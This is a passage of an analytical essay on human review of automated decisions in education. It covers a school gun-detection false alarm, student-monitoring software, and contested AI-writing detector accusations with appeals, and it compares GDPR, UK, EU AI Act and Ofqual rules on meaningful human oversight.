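In The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, Allen said that several officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. Omnilert's monitoring team had reviewed the image first and mistakenly passed it on to the district because it closely resembled a gun. The district's reviewers correctly judged that it did not show a gun, but the principal acted on the alert without taking their review into account.

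Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and found that fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police, according to The Banner's account of the report. The principal opened it from a text message on her phone and enlarged the image. The inspector general concluded that zooming in could make a user overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal said she noticed the text only after she had watched the video, tried to reach the safety staff, and heard from the police that the grounds were clear.

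Four students sued the district, the police and Omnilert in November 2026. They allege that the principal overrode the cancellation, and that responding officers had the picture but drew their guns without first looking at it, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. They also allege that officers handcuffed and searched all four students, and that the alert had a 90% confidence rating, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. No court has ruled on these claims. The claim that the principal overrode the cancellation is hard to reconcile with the inspector general's account, which says she hadn't seen it.

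The district was unclear about the principal's authority. Its spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school's police officer, but later said that administrators are expected to deal directly with the central security office. The principal was looking at what seemed to be a picture of a gun, and it is hard to blame her for not knowing a rule that the district couldn't state straight away. The district told investigators that it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but it had no attendance records to prove it.

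In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, the superintendent says that "humans have to verify" a threat before the police respond. The official process required this, but the principal bypassed it by reporting the alert to the school's police officer. Cancelling an alert in the software doesn't call back officers who are already on their way. The report also warned that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

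Sending an alert to many people makes this kind of failure more likely. Suppose that each of 15 recipients has a 1% chance of missing a cancellation and setting off a police response. (The rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that they act independently.) The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14%.

With three recipients it would be about 3%. A district has a reason to alert more than one person, since somebody might be asleep or driving when a real gun appears, but a few people are usually enough. If each of three recipients misses one alert in five, all three will miss the same alert only once in 125 alerts.

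The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format, and that school executives and police train together twice a year. The reviewers had not needed more training to recognise a bag of crisps, so the recommendations rightly deal with what went wrong after the review.

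Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". This is a fine rule for software, but it goes too far when applied to people. Reviewers might cancel an alert about a real gun, and a principal who can see the gun from her window should call the police even if the alert was canceled. A better rule would ensure that she and any officer or dispatcher she calls see the cancellation. She could then overrule it only deliberately, and she would have to say what she knew that the reviewers didn't.

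The inspector general also found that the software showed no racial bias and had reacted to the position and movement of Allen's hand. Allen and his three friends are Black. Allen's grandfather doubts the finding, and he also questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students. The finding about the software doesn't resolve that question, because a person's decision about what to do with an alert can be biased even if the alert was neutral.

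### Whether monitoring prevents harm

Districts accept these risks because they believe monitoring saves lives. School officials in Lawrence say it has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a school board member there said "sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good". GoGuardian estimates that Beacon has prevented physical harm to 18,623 students since March 2020.

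Monitoring software can find things that adults would miss. At a school in West Palm Beach, Florida, two students typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it. A student journalist who interviewed the teacher told Lurye that the monitoring program Lightspeed Alert had caught the message and that "they were taken away like five minutes later". In a letter to US senators, Gaggle (2021) described a man in Michigan who tried to send pornographic videos to an 11-year-old at a school in New York State. The company says it intercepted the emails and told the district, which contacted the police. That alert warranted an immediate police report.

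A case like that is easier to check than an estimate of harm prevented, because the emails existed and the police investigated. The number of students Beacon has protected depends on how many would have been hurt without it. Suppose staff talk to 100 students after alerts and none of them comes to harm. If 5 would have been hurt had nobody stepped in, but a friend or parent would have stepped in for 3 of those, the software prevented harm to 2. Counting all 100 as saved would overstate its effect fiftyfold, though it would also be wrong to call the alerts useless.

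Outside researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing similar districts with and without monitoring, or by following what happened to students after alerts, but they mostly lack the data. Lurye reports that the companies closely guard their false-alert rates, and the Lawrence figures became public only through a records request. WUSF (2025) likewise found little public data on how often alerts are false or how many students suffer lasting effects from what follows. The figures from Lawrence and Polk County show that schools often act on alerts and often find nothing, but they can't show whether monitoring reduces the number of children who die.

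Opinions about monitoring depend on who is asked. GoGuardian says that 87% of the Beacon users it surveyed think their students and communities are safer because of it. Their schools chose the product, and the survey doesn't show what students or parents think. According to a Washington Post report listed in the AI Incident Database, some students in Lawrence stop over a class presentation or an email and ask each other, "Will this get Gaggled?" Newsday quotes a father who didn't know that his children's former schools in Oklahoma used such software.

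The review itself causes some of the harm. At least six students in Vancouver, Washington, may have been outed to school officials after they wrote about being gay or transgender or about gender dysphoria, according to school district records reported by Newsday. In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ+ advocate said that a Gaggle alert about self-harm had outed a student to their family. A counsellor can decide that a student is in no danger and close the alert, but she has still read the message, and she can't undo a call that someone has already made to the parents.

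## AI-writing detectors, accusations and appeals

The fourth premise of the argument for human review is that the person affected can have any remaining error undone. Accusations of AI writing are a fair test of this premise because universities usually let students appeal. A university can also restore a mark or delete a finding of misconduct, whereas a school can't take back a phone call to a pupil's parents. In some of the best-documented cases, though, the university rejected the appeal, and a court or an ombudsman had to reopen the matter.

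### What a detector score means

Turnitin's AI-writing percentage is the share of an essay's sentences, excluding headings, lists and references, that its model labels as AI writing. A score of 84% therefore doesn't mean there is an 84% chance that the student cheated.

Language models tend to choose highly probable next words, which makes their writing more predictable than people's. Turnitin trained its detector on examples of both kinds of writing. The detector combines many learned patterns instead of following rules that a person could read, and the company concedes that individual predictions "may not always be explainable in simple feature-by-feature terms".

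An AI-writing detector's score is much harder to check than a grade or a plagiarism match. The Greek teachers who reviewed a planted grade could count the right answers. A lecturer who doubts Turnitin's Similarity score, which measures how much of an essay matches other documents, can compare the essay with the matching source. AI-writing detectors have no matching source to show, and Chambers and Kelley (2026) explain in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* that nobody can cross-check the results because the detectors can't provide evidence for them. Highlighting shows which sentences the detector flagged but doesn't explain why.

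Rereading an essay after seeing its detector score also adds very little evidence, even if the lecturer decides that it sounds like a machine. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked five admissions officers to judge essays from applicants to a master's programme. The detector GPTZero had classified about half of the essays as AI-generated. Given one essay of each kind, the officers would have found the AI essay more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. About a third of the essays they thought were probably AI-generated were human-written according to GPTZero. Because GPTZero's classifications were used as the answer key, these figures measure how often the officers agreed with it.

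### How often detectors are wrong

Turnitin aims to keep false positives below 1% for documents it scores above 20%, and tests each new model on over 700,000 papers from before ChatGPT. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* reports that, in one set of company tests, the detector wrongly flagged 0.7% of 800,000 papers submitted before 2019, and caught 84.2% of AI-written documents in a smaller test. Turnitin accepts missing some AI writing to keep false positives low, so an essay it scores at 50% could contain as much as 65% AI writing.

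Turnitin's warning against acting on the score alone makes sense even at these error rates. At a false positive rate of 0.7%, a university that ran 50,000 human-written essays through the detector would wrongly flag about 350 of them. The average rate also doesn't show which students would be wrongly flagged.

The best-known evidence of bias dates from 2023, when Stanford University researchers ran seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. According to Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, the detectors wrongly classified over 61% of these essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes with native speakers' essays. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which recounts the study, links the errors to predictable wording. When the researchers used ChatGPT to make the vocabulary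 in the TOEFL essays sound more native, the detectors flagged significantly fewer of them.

Newer commercial detectors do much better on this kind of test. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on applications from 2020 to 2022, almost all written before ChatGPT came out, and it classified virtually none of the essays as AI-written. It showed no sign of making more mistakes with international applicants or with people who had taken an English test. GPTZero gave the researchers free access, and they counted only its high-confidence verdicts, which keeps false positives down. Their main results were similar with Pangram, a rival detector. The 61% figure therefore doesn't describe the best detectors of 2026.

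Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015 through the detectors Pangram and GPTZero. They then had the language model Gemini 3 Flash produce new versions of the abstracts, and put those versions through a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites text to evade detectors.

| Version of the abstract | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
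|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Original, polished by AI | 64% | 38% |
| Written by AI from the article | 97% | 84% |
| All AI versions, after the humanizer | 1.5% | 4% |

Karr and colleagues conclude that honest students who use AI to polish their language are more likely to be punished than cheats who use a humanizer. They call the polishing "light", but this understates it, because they asked the model to improve the prose without limiting it to grammar. Some universities would count that as misconduct. Even so, a student who used AI to reword their own argument may get the same detector score as a student who had no argument of their own, so a panel can't use the score to distinguish between them.

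Neither group of researchers tested Turnitin, the detector used in many of the accusations students have contested. Their tests on old texts also can't settle the harder disputes, which often involve a student who had some help with her English.

An accused student might try to clear herself with a second detector, but free ones vary wildly. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 openly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. One detector flagged practically none of them and another flagged them all. Polishing by human editors lowered one detector's false positive rate from 17% to 8% and raised another's from 25% to 32%. (One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.)

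There is less evidence about autistic writers. Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums, and a gap remained when the researchers cut the posts to equal length. They couldn't be sure who was autistic, and the detector is old, so the result is mainly a reason to test current detectors.

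### Newby v. Adelphi University

In November 2024, Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted an essay for a course on world civilisation. He is autistic, and a tutor from the university's support programme had helped him with the essay. Turnitin gave it a score of 100%. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero, met Newby three days later and reported him for misconduct the same day.

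According to the judge's decision in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), Oelze wrote in his report that Newby denied having AI fabricate the essay but said he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant. Grammarly can correct grammar or generate text, and Turnitin says its detector mostly ignores the corrections but will probably flag the generated text. Newby maintained that he hadn't used AI to write the essay, and sent the academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe, results from two other detectors that put the chance of AI writing at 0%.

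On 3 December, Lacombe notified Newby that Oelze had found him responsible, and ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop. The decision describes no hearing before this. Lacombe and Oelze apparently each thought the other was judging the case. On 4 December, Oelze emailed Newby to say he had expected Lacombe's team to examine the file and decide for itself. Instead, he wrote, "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again".

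Newby appealed to Lacombe, complaining that he had not been given a fair hearing or an adviser. Lacombe rejected the appeal two days later, saying that a group of faculty had reviewed the case and found that Oelze's evidence met the university's standards.

Orion Newby's penalty for alleged AI plagiarism was only a workshop, but his parents hired a lawyer after learning that a second alleged offence could mean expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*. In January 2026, fourteen months after the accusation, Justice Randy Sue Marber of the New York Supreme Court, a state trial court, annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to expunge it from Newby's record.

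Marber could consider only whether Adelphi had acted arbitrarily or had failed to substantially follow its own rules. She found that it had done both. Oelze's email undermined the accusation on which the later decisions were based. Adelphi's code of conduct entitled Newby to an adviser of his choice, but he hadn't had one. Lacombe had not considered the two favourable detector results. He had also decided the appeal against his own original finding, which Marber thought defeated the purpose of an appeal.

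Marber did not find that Newby was innocent of using AI to cheat, although CBS News reported that the court had. She also didn't rule on whether Turnitin's detector is accurate. The two scores of 0% are not much better evidence than the 100%, because nobody can check any of them against the essay. Adelphi was wrong to count one score and ignore the others.

Other students can't rely on getting the same result. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) notes that American courts have historically been reluctant to overturn universities' academic integrity decisions.

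### Thousands of referrals at Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University (ACU) registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. These figures come from internal documents described by Bergin (2025) in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, an investigation for the Australian broadcaster ABC. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated". She said ACU had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation, and that about half of confirmed breaches involved AI.

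The 90% is a share of accusations, while the half is a share of confirmed breaches. The two figures are also hard to reconcile. If only 600 of 6,000 accusations concerned something other than AI, and those accounted for half of the confirmed breaches, ACU confirmed at most 1,200 breaches. If it also dismissed a quarter of the accusations, or 1,500, then more than half ended in neither a dismissal nor a confirmed breach. Some may have been unresolved or have led to a lesser finding, but the 90% may also be too high, as Broadley implied. The 1,500 would include accusations unrelated to AI, so it isn't a count of students wrongly accused of using it.

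ACU told staff in 2024 that the detector's score "cannot be used as the sole evidence" for an allegation, and that its integrity team would dismiss cases with no other indication of AI use. Broadley says the university dismissed such cases immediately. But emails and documents that Bergin obtained indicate that ACU regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone. A paramedic student whose essay had scored 84% sent dozens of pages of evidence in his defence. When he asked for further evidence against him, ACU sent him a copy of the same essay without the highlighting.

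Another student, 22-year-old Madeleine, was on her final nursing placement when ACU accused her of using AI. ACU took six months to clear her. During that time, her transcript said "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs, and she believes this is part of the reason she didn't get one.

ACU's integrity officers also asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice that Broadley says has ended. The university switched off Turnitin's AI score on 17 March 2025 and described the change to staff as a pilot (ACU, 2025). Lecturers can still refer students for suspected AI use, but they need other evidence.

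### Six complaints to an ombudsman

Students in England and Wales can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), an ombudsman, after their university has rejected their appeal. In July 2025 the OIA published six summaries of complaints about AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*. In the table, vivas are oral examinations.

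| Who complained | Evidence of AI use | Result of the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic student | Detector report and comparison with earlier essays | Upheld |
| International student who had used Grammarly | Turnitin score and poor answers in a viva | Upheld |
| International student who had looked up synonyms | Turnitin score and an alleged admission in a viva | Partly upheld, though a finding of collusion stood |
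| Postgraduate | Turnitin score and references that didn't exist | Settled when the university offered to reconsider |
| Student who admitted using AI in a dissertation | The admission, viva answers and draft notes | Not upheld |
| MBA student who thought a marker had used AI | A detector that the student ran on the feedback | Not upheld |

In the first four cases, the student disputed the accusation and the university had already rejected an appeal. The OIA didn't decide whether any of these students had used AI. When it finds a procedural error in a disciplinary case, it usually recommends that the university set the outcome aside and repeat the process from the point of the error, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The same university therefore usually rehears the case. Only one of the four summaries, the autistic student's, records that the university then cleared the student.

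That student had a good argument, and the panel should have taken it more seriously. OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* reports that the software had flagged an earlier essay, which the university accepted the student had written without AI. If a detector with a 0.7% false positive rate made its mistakes at random, it would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of wrongly flagging both of two given essays. Repeated false alarms are much more likely if something in a student's style keeps setting off the detector. An earlier false alarm is therefore a reason to doubt the next flag, although a panel could easily see two flags as a pattern of cheating.

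Six published cases can't show how often universities get these decisions wrong. The OIA receives few complaints about AI and thinks students given light penalties may not bother to complain.

### What makes an appeal real

An accused student first needs to see the evidence. Students can see Turnitin's AI report only if an instructor downloads and shares it. OIA's *Casework note* on AI complaints tells universities to provide all relevant evidence, including detector reports, in time for the student to respond. OIA found that the university in the Grammarly case shared nothing before the viva. In the autistic student's case, the panel compared the essay with other work without giving the student a fair chance to comment on the comparison.

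Even after seeing the report, a student can't rebut a highlighted sentence when the software gives no reason for highlighting it. She also can't easily prove that she didn't use AI, so the burden of proof matters more here than in an ordinary plagiarism case. The OIA's note puts that burden on the university. At Adelphi, by Oelze's account, a student was responsible by default. A number that nobody can explain is then effectively enough to find a student responsible unless she can disprove it.

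The university therefore needs evidence that a person can examine. References that appear to be invented are better evidence than a score because anyone can look them up, but they aren't conclusive, since a careless student may have muddled real ones. The postgraduate in the fourth case said that this had happened and produced the correct sources and earlier drafts. The OIA was concerned that the university hadn't shown why it found this unconvincing.

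Notes and drafts show how an essay developed. In the synonyms case, the university had stated in its procedures that it would ask for them, but it didn't consider any. But a cheat can fabricate drafts, and an honest student may write an essay in one sitting. It seems fair to count drafts in a student's favour without treating their absence as proof of guilt, at least if nobody told her beforehand to keep them.

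An oral discussion, or viva, can show whether the student understands what she submitted. But if the university holds it months later, she may have forgotten much of the essay. The student in the Grammarly case said this had happened. The OIA also criticised the viva in that case for testing subject knowledge without asking how the student had worked on the assignment.

Students' answers in a viva can also be used against them unfairly. The student in the synonyms case said they had used Google to find synonyms because English wasn't their first language. The panel treated this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA could see the mistake because there was a full transcript. If the university had kept only the panel's summary, the student would have had no way to disprove the supposed admission.

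The person who hears the appeal should not have made the first decision, as Lacombe had. The new reviewer should also re-examine the evidence, because if she checks only whether the first panel followed procedure, she may uphold a wrong finding. She also has to decide while a correction can still help, which for Madeleine would have meant before employers had filled their graduate jobs. Universities could reduce this kind of harm by not marking a transcript until an accusation is proven.

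A university can follow a fair procedure and still punish real misconduct. In the dissertation case, the university had made its rules on AI clear and considered the student's admission, viva answers, draft notes and responses to the allegation. The student wanted some credit for honesty, but the OIA let the mark of zero stand.

In the MBA student's complaint, it was the marker who was suspected of using AI. A detector had suggested that AI wrote part of the feedback on a dissertation, and the university replied that such tools weren't conclusive or reliable. The OIA thought it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account of how they had done the marking. Universities should likewise give more weight to a student's explanation of how she wrote an essay than to a detector's result.

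### What honest students lose without detection

The main objection to giving up detectors is that honest students lose out to those who cheat. Isley and colleagues found that 56% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI, although the programme required them to attest that they hadn't used it. Essay quality improved after ChatGPT's release, especially in grammar, style and clarity. In *Catch them or trust them?*, Roberts cites Turnitin's figure that 10% of Australian tertiary submissions from October 2025 to April 2026 contained more than 80% AI writing. Some of that use may have been allowed, but a student who obeys a ban on AI has reason to resent a university that makes no effort to enforce it.

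In the admissions study, however, honest applicants don't seem to have lost out on average. In 2023 and 2024, applicants to the programme, which ran no detectors, were about 3.5 percentage points less likely to get in if they submitted AI-written essays than similar applicants who didn't, although the comparison may have missed some differences between the groups. In the researchers' experiment, admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for the essays' quality and GPTZero's result.

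This result should also worry opponents of detectors. Some honest applicants probably lost marks because a reader wrongly suspected them, and they had nothing to appeal because nobody had accused them. If a university switches off its detector, its lecturers will still suspect students, and they may be less accurate than the software. The university needs a rule that lecturers either raise a suspicion openly or leave it out of the mark.

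Aformeziem proposes redesigning assessment, with staged submissions, oral defences and more attention to how students work. The University of Waterloo in Canada dropped Turnitin's AI detection in September 2025, and Curtin University in Australia followed in January 2026. The University of Sydney has a "two-lane" system that allows AI in certain assessments. Danny Liu, who helped develop it, told Bergin that the university wants to verify "whether a student is learning, not whether they're cheating".

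Redesigning assessments costs money. Charles Knight, commenting on Aformeziem's article, calls the take-home essay the mass-produced hamburger of assessment and argues that none of the proposed fixes for it works. Aformeziem concedes that the alternatives take more staff time per student, and that this is why universities turned to detectors. Talking to each of 300 students for five minutes about an essay would take 25 hours. A quicker option might be to pick 30 of them at random, which would take two and a half hours. Because anyone could be picked, every student would have a reason to understand what they submitted, and an invitation to discuss an essay wouldn't be an accusation.

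## What the law counts as human review

Newby won his case because Adelphi had broken its own rules, so a student at a university with looser rules might have lost. European data protection law sets a minimum that an institution's own rules can't override. The test is whether a person really took part in the decision, and clicking "approve" may not be enough.

### "Solely" in European law

The main provision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards,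 or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the result, give their side and ask for a human to intervene.

Human review can therefore come before or after a decision is made. If someone takes a real part in making the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply. If nobody does and an exception allows the automated decision, the person affected can ask for human review afterwards. A student whose lecturer properly reviewed a proposed grade has no right under Article 22 to a second review, although her university's own rules may give her one.

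Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation cannot escape the article by having an employee press a button. The reviewer's involvement has to be more than a token gesture, and she needs the authority and competence to change the decision. She should also consider all the relevant data. The guidelines are not law, but the authorities that wrote them also enforce the GDPR.

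The guidelines mention university admission as a decision that can be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. A mark that determines whether a student graduates is presumably significant enough too, while a mark on a weekly quiz presumably isn't. Many school decisions fall between these two.

### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA described its methods only in general terms and argued that the bank had made the decision.

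The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). According to Verfassungsblog (2023), nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the scores automatically or that Article 22 covers the refusal of credit. The harder question was whether a score is itself a decision. The court relied on the German judges' finding that a low score almost always leads lenders to refuse credit. According to the law firm Michalsons, it held that calculating a score is an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract. Otherwise applicants could not have obtained an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency, which could, would have had no duty to.

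The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. An organisation can break it even if nobody complains, which matters for students who never learn that software graded them.

A misconduct panel that nearly always follows a detector's score closely resembles the bank in the SCHUFA ruling. However, that ruling is about credit agencies and contracts, so applying it to a university is an inference. Responsibility may also be divided differently, because SCHUFA produced scores on its own behalf, while a grading vendor often processes essays on a university's instructions. The university would then be responsible for both the software's proposed grade and the lecturer's approval of it.

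A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that a reviewer is rubber-stamping. If software gets 95 grades in 100 right, a lecturer who reads every script with perfect judgment will agree with it 95 times. To tell her from a colleague who clicks through the list, a court would need to know what each had read.

### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after Brexit but has since replaced it. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of software to evaluate things such as a person's performance or behaviour. Section 80 came into force on 5 February 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in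 the UK (Part I)*.

The word "meaningful" puts the European guidelines' test into statute, but failing it now has much milder consequences. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* explains that the Act largely removes the general prohibition, but keeps it for significant decisions based even partly on special category data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. Data protection law therefore allows a university to let software grade essays without any human involvement if it provides safeguards. The government's guide to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lists them: the university has to tell students about significant decisions and let them make representations, challenge the result and obtain human intervention.

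Software that acts on signs of depression or self-harm may still come under the stricter rule, because a message about a pupil's depression is arguably health data. In most of the cases described earlier, though, a person at the school decided what to do after the alert, so the outcome of the test would depend on how much they had looked into the alert.

The Act doesn't set a minimum time or number of documents for human involvement to count as meaningful. Ministers can make regulations on this, and Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for them. Kennedys also reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, intended to publish updated guidance in spring 2026.

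### What the EU AI Act will require

Data protection law asks whether a person was involved in a decision. The EU's AI Act also regulates whether the software and the institution put her in a position to do the job. Its strictest ordinary duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists four educational uses:

- deciding who gets into an institution or which one a person attends
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
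- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can access
- monitoring students and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

Automated grading falls under the second, so it can be high-risk. An AI-writing detector run on an exam script seems to fall under the fourth, but it is less clear whether a take-home essay counts as a "test". The list doesn't mention classroom chat filters or software that scans school accounts for threats, so neither is high-risk under the education heading, even if an alert from the scanning software brings the police to a school.

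The Act can exempt tools with a limited role. One example in its preamble is software that checks, after a teacher has finished marking, whether she has departed from her usual grading pattern. Because the check comes after she has marked the work, it can't anchor her first judgment.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires the institution using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

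Laws rarely name a psychological bias, and lawmakers were right to recognise that a reviewer with full authority may still defer to the system. But a developer might try to satisfy this part of Article 14 with a paragraph in the manual and a warning on the screen. The Greek teachers already distrusted AI, yet they corrected less of a harsh error when they thought an AI had made it. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

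These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Until then, a European university that grades with AI has to comply with the GDPR but not with Article 14.

### England's standards for classroom AI

The AI Act's education list does not include chat filters. They get much more attention in the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards for England. The department wrote the standards, updated on 19 January 2026, mainly for companies that supply schools and colleges.

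Under the standards, a filter should work throughout a conversation, across languages and common misspellings, and with an "appropriate contextual understanding". Skill Struck's filter would have difficulty meeting the last of these, because it ignores context and can flag a monster story before Claude sees it. When a product blocks something, it should immediately tell the pupil that it did so and why, in language suited to her age.

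The product should also record prompts and responses, and alert a local supervisor to harmful content or to a disclosure that suggests a child may be at risk. Every school in England has a designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. The supplier should require the lead's contact details during setup, confirm them before switching the product on, and send the lead high-risk alerts within an agreed time. This addresses a weakness in Khanmigo's system, where the list of administrators who receive serious alerts starts out empty.

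Pupils should also be able to reach a person. If the product detects distress, it should direct them to teachers, family, friends or crisis services and, where appropriate, alert the safeguarding lead. It should look for signs such as night-time spikes in use and phrases like "no one will help".

The department asks for a formal complaints mechanism to escalate safety problems with the software, but not for a way to remove a wrong flag from a pupil's record. It also doesn't require anyone to review a flag before the school acts on it, or limit the number of false flags. It mentions the burden on supervisors only when it describes the reports they receive. A product could meet the standards on alerts and still send a teacher more alerts than she can read.

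The standards treat marking tools as a separate use, and the department doesn't include them among its examples of products that need filtering and monitoring. The general parts on security, privacy, testing and complaints do cover marking tools, but none requires a teacher to check the marks.

The current standards create no penalties of their own. The online safety charity SWGfL described the first version, from January 2025, as non-statutory, and the current text says what products "should" do and that schools "may" find it helpful, though a ministerial answer carried by Parallel Parliament's *Schools* calls the standards safeguards that developers "must meet". A supplier that ignores them might lose sales, and might also break one of the laws they refer to, such as the UK GDPR or the Equality Act.

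### Ofqual's rule for exam marks

Ofqual, which regulates qualifications and assessments in England, has a firmer rule. In September 2023 it told exam boards and other awarding organisations that AI may not be the sole marker of students' work (Ofqual, 2024). *Using AI in marking* (Ofqual, 2026) repeats that using AI as the sole marker would break Ofqual's regulations, which require human judgment in marking decisions, and calls AI "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026 and said its regulatory approach "remains the same" (notice reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*).

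Ofqual's first reason is that AI marking may be biased or inaccurate, which better models could change. Its second is that students have a right to challenge a mark and have it reviewed, and Ofqual doubts that this right means much if nobody can reliably explain how the AI arrived at the mark. That problem could remain even if AI marking became accurate, because a student who gets the right mark may still want to know how it was decided.

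The rule allows some automatic marking. Ofqual distinguishes AI from computer-based marking in which human experts set the marking scheme and the system can't depart from it. It also sees promise in using AI to check human marking and train new examiners. Ian Bauckham, the chief regulator, told MPs that AI could look for unexpected patterns in examiners' marks, as Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework* reports.

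Like "solely automated", the term "sole marker" leaves open how much the person must do. Ofqual's definition of an assessor, quoted in Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, helps to answer this. It describes a person who uses criteria to judge the level of attainment a learner has shown, and someone who approves a mark without seeing what the learner wrote has hardly done that.

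### Two hundred grades in an hour

A lecturer could approve a grading program's proposed marks for 200 essays within an hour without opening a single essay. She would spend at most 18 seconds on average on each mark. She would have the expertise to change any of them, and the university's records would show that a human approved every one.

| Rule | Is her approval enough? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
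| GDPR, Article 22 | Almost certainly not, because she considered none of the work | Unlawful if the marks matter enough and no exception applies |
| UK Act of 2025 | Probably not | Lawful with safeguards, if the program used no special category data |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Doubtful | The university may have failed to arrange proper oversight |
| Department for Education standards | They set no test for marks | Nothing |
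| Ofqual's rules, if these were marks for a regulated qualification | No | The awarding organisation would be in breach |

The GDPR's exceptions wouldn't help the university much. Students can hardly give free consent if refusing means going without a mark. The university would also struggle to argue that automated grading is necessary for its contract with them, since lecturers were marking by hand a few years ago.

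Under the British rules, students would be able to demand a human marker, but the university has to offer the safeguards only if it recognises that its lecturer's involvement wasn't meaningful. If it believes its own records, it will tell students that a lecturer marked their essays, and they will have no reason to ask for the safeguards. A log showing that she never opened the files would prove that she hadn't marked them, but someone would have to know to request it.

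Suppose she had opened 20 scripts at random and agreed with the program on all of them. That would be better than opening none, but it wouldn't involve her in the other 180 decisions. It also wouldn't be very strong evidence that the program marks accurately. If 20 of the 200 marks were wrong, a random sample of 20 would miss all of them about one time in nine.

The law can also discourage a better way of dividing work between AI and people. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, results were most accurate when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people handled the rest. If a university graded this way, the confident cases would be solely automated decisions, and Article 22 would forbid them if the marks were significant enough, unless an exception applied. Having a lecturer glance at every mark might look legally safer but produce worse grades. British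 law now permits this division of work, provided the university tells students and lets them challenge the result.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks the problem is more fundamental than badly drafted tests. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 human oversight policies and argued that such rules can make things worse. His argument concerns government but applies readily to public schools and universities.

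He observes that policymakers rely on human oversight to protect people from faulty algorithms. Some policies restrict decisions made by software alone, others stress that officials may overrule the software, and others require "meaningful" human input. The European and British rules fit this description well, although Article 14 adds duties for developers.

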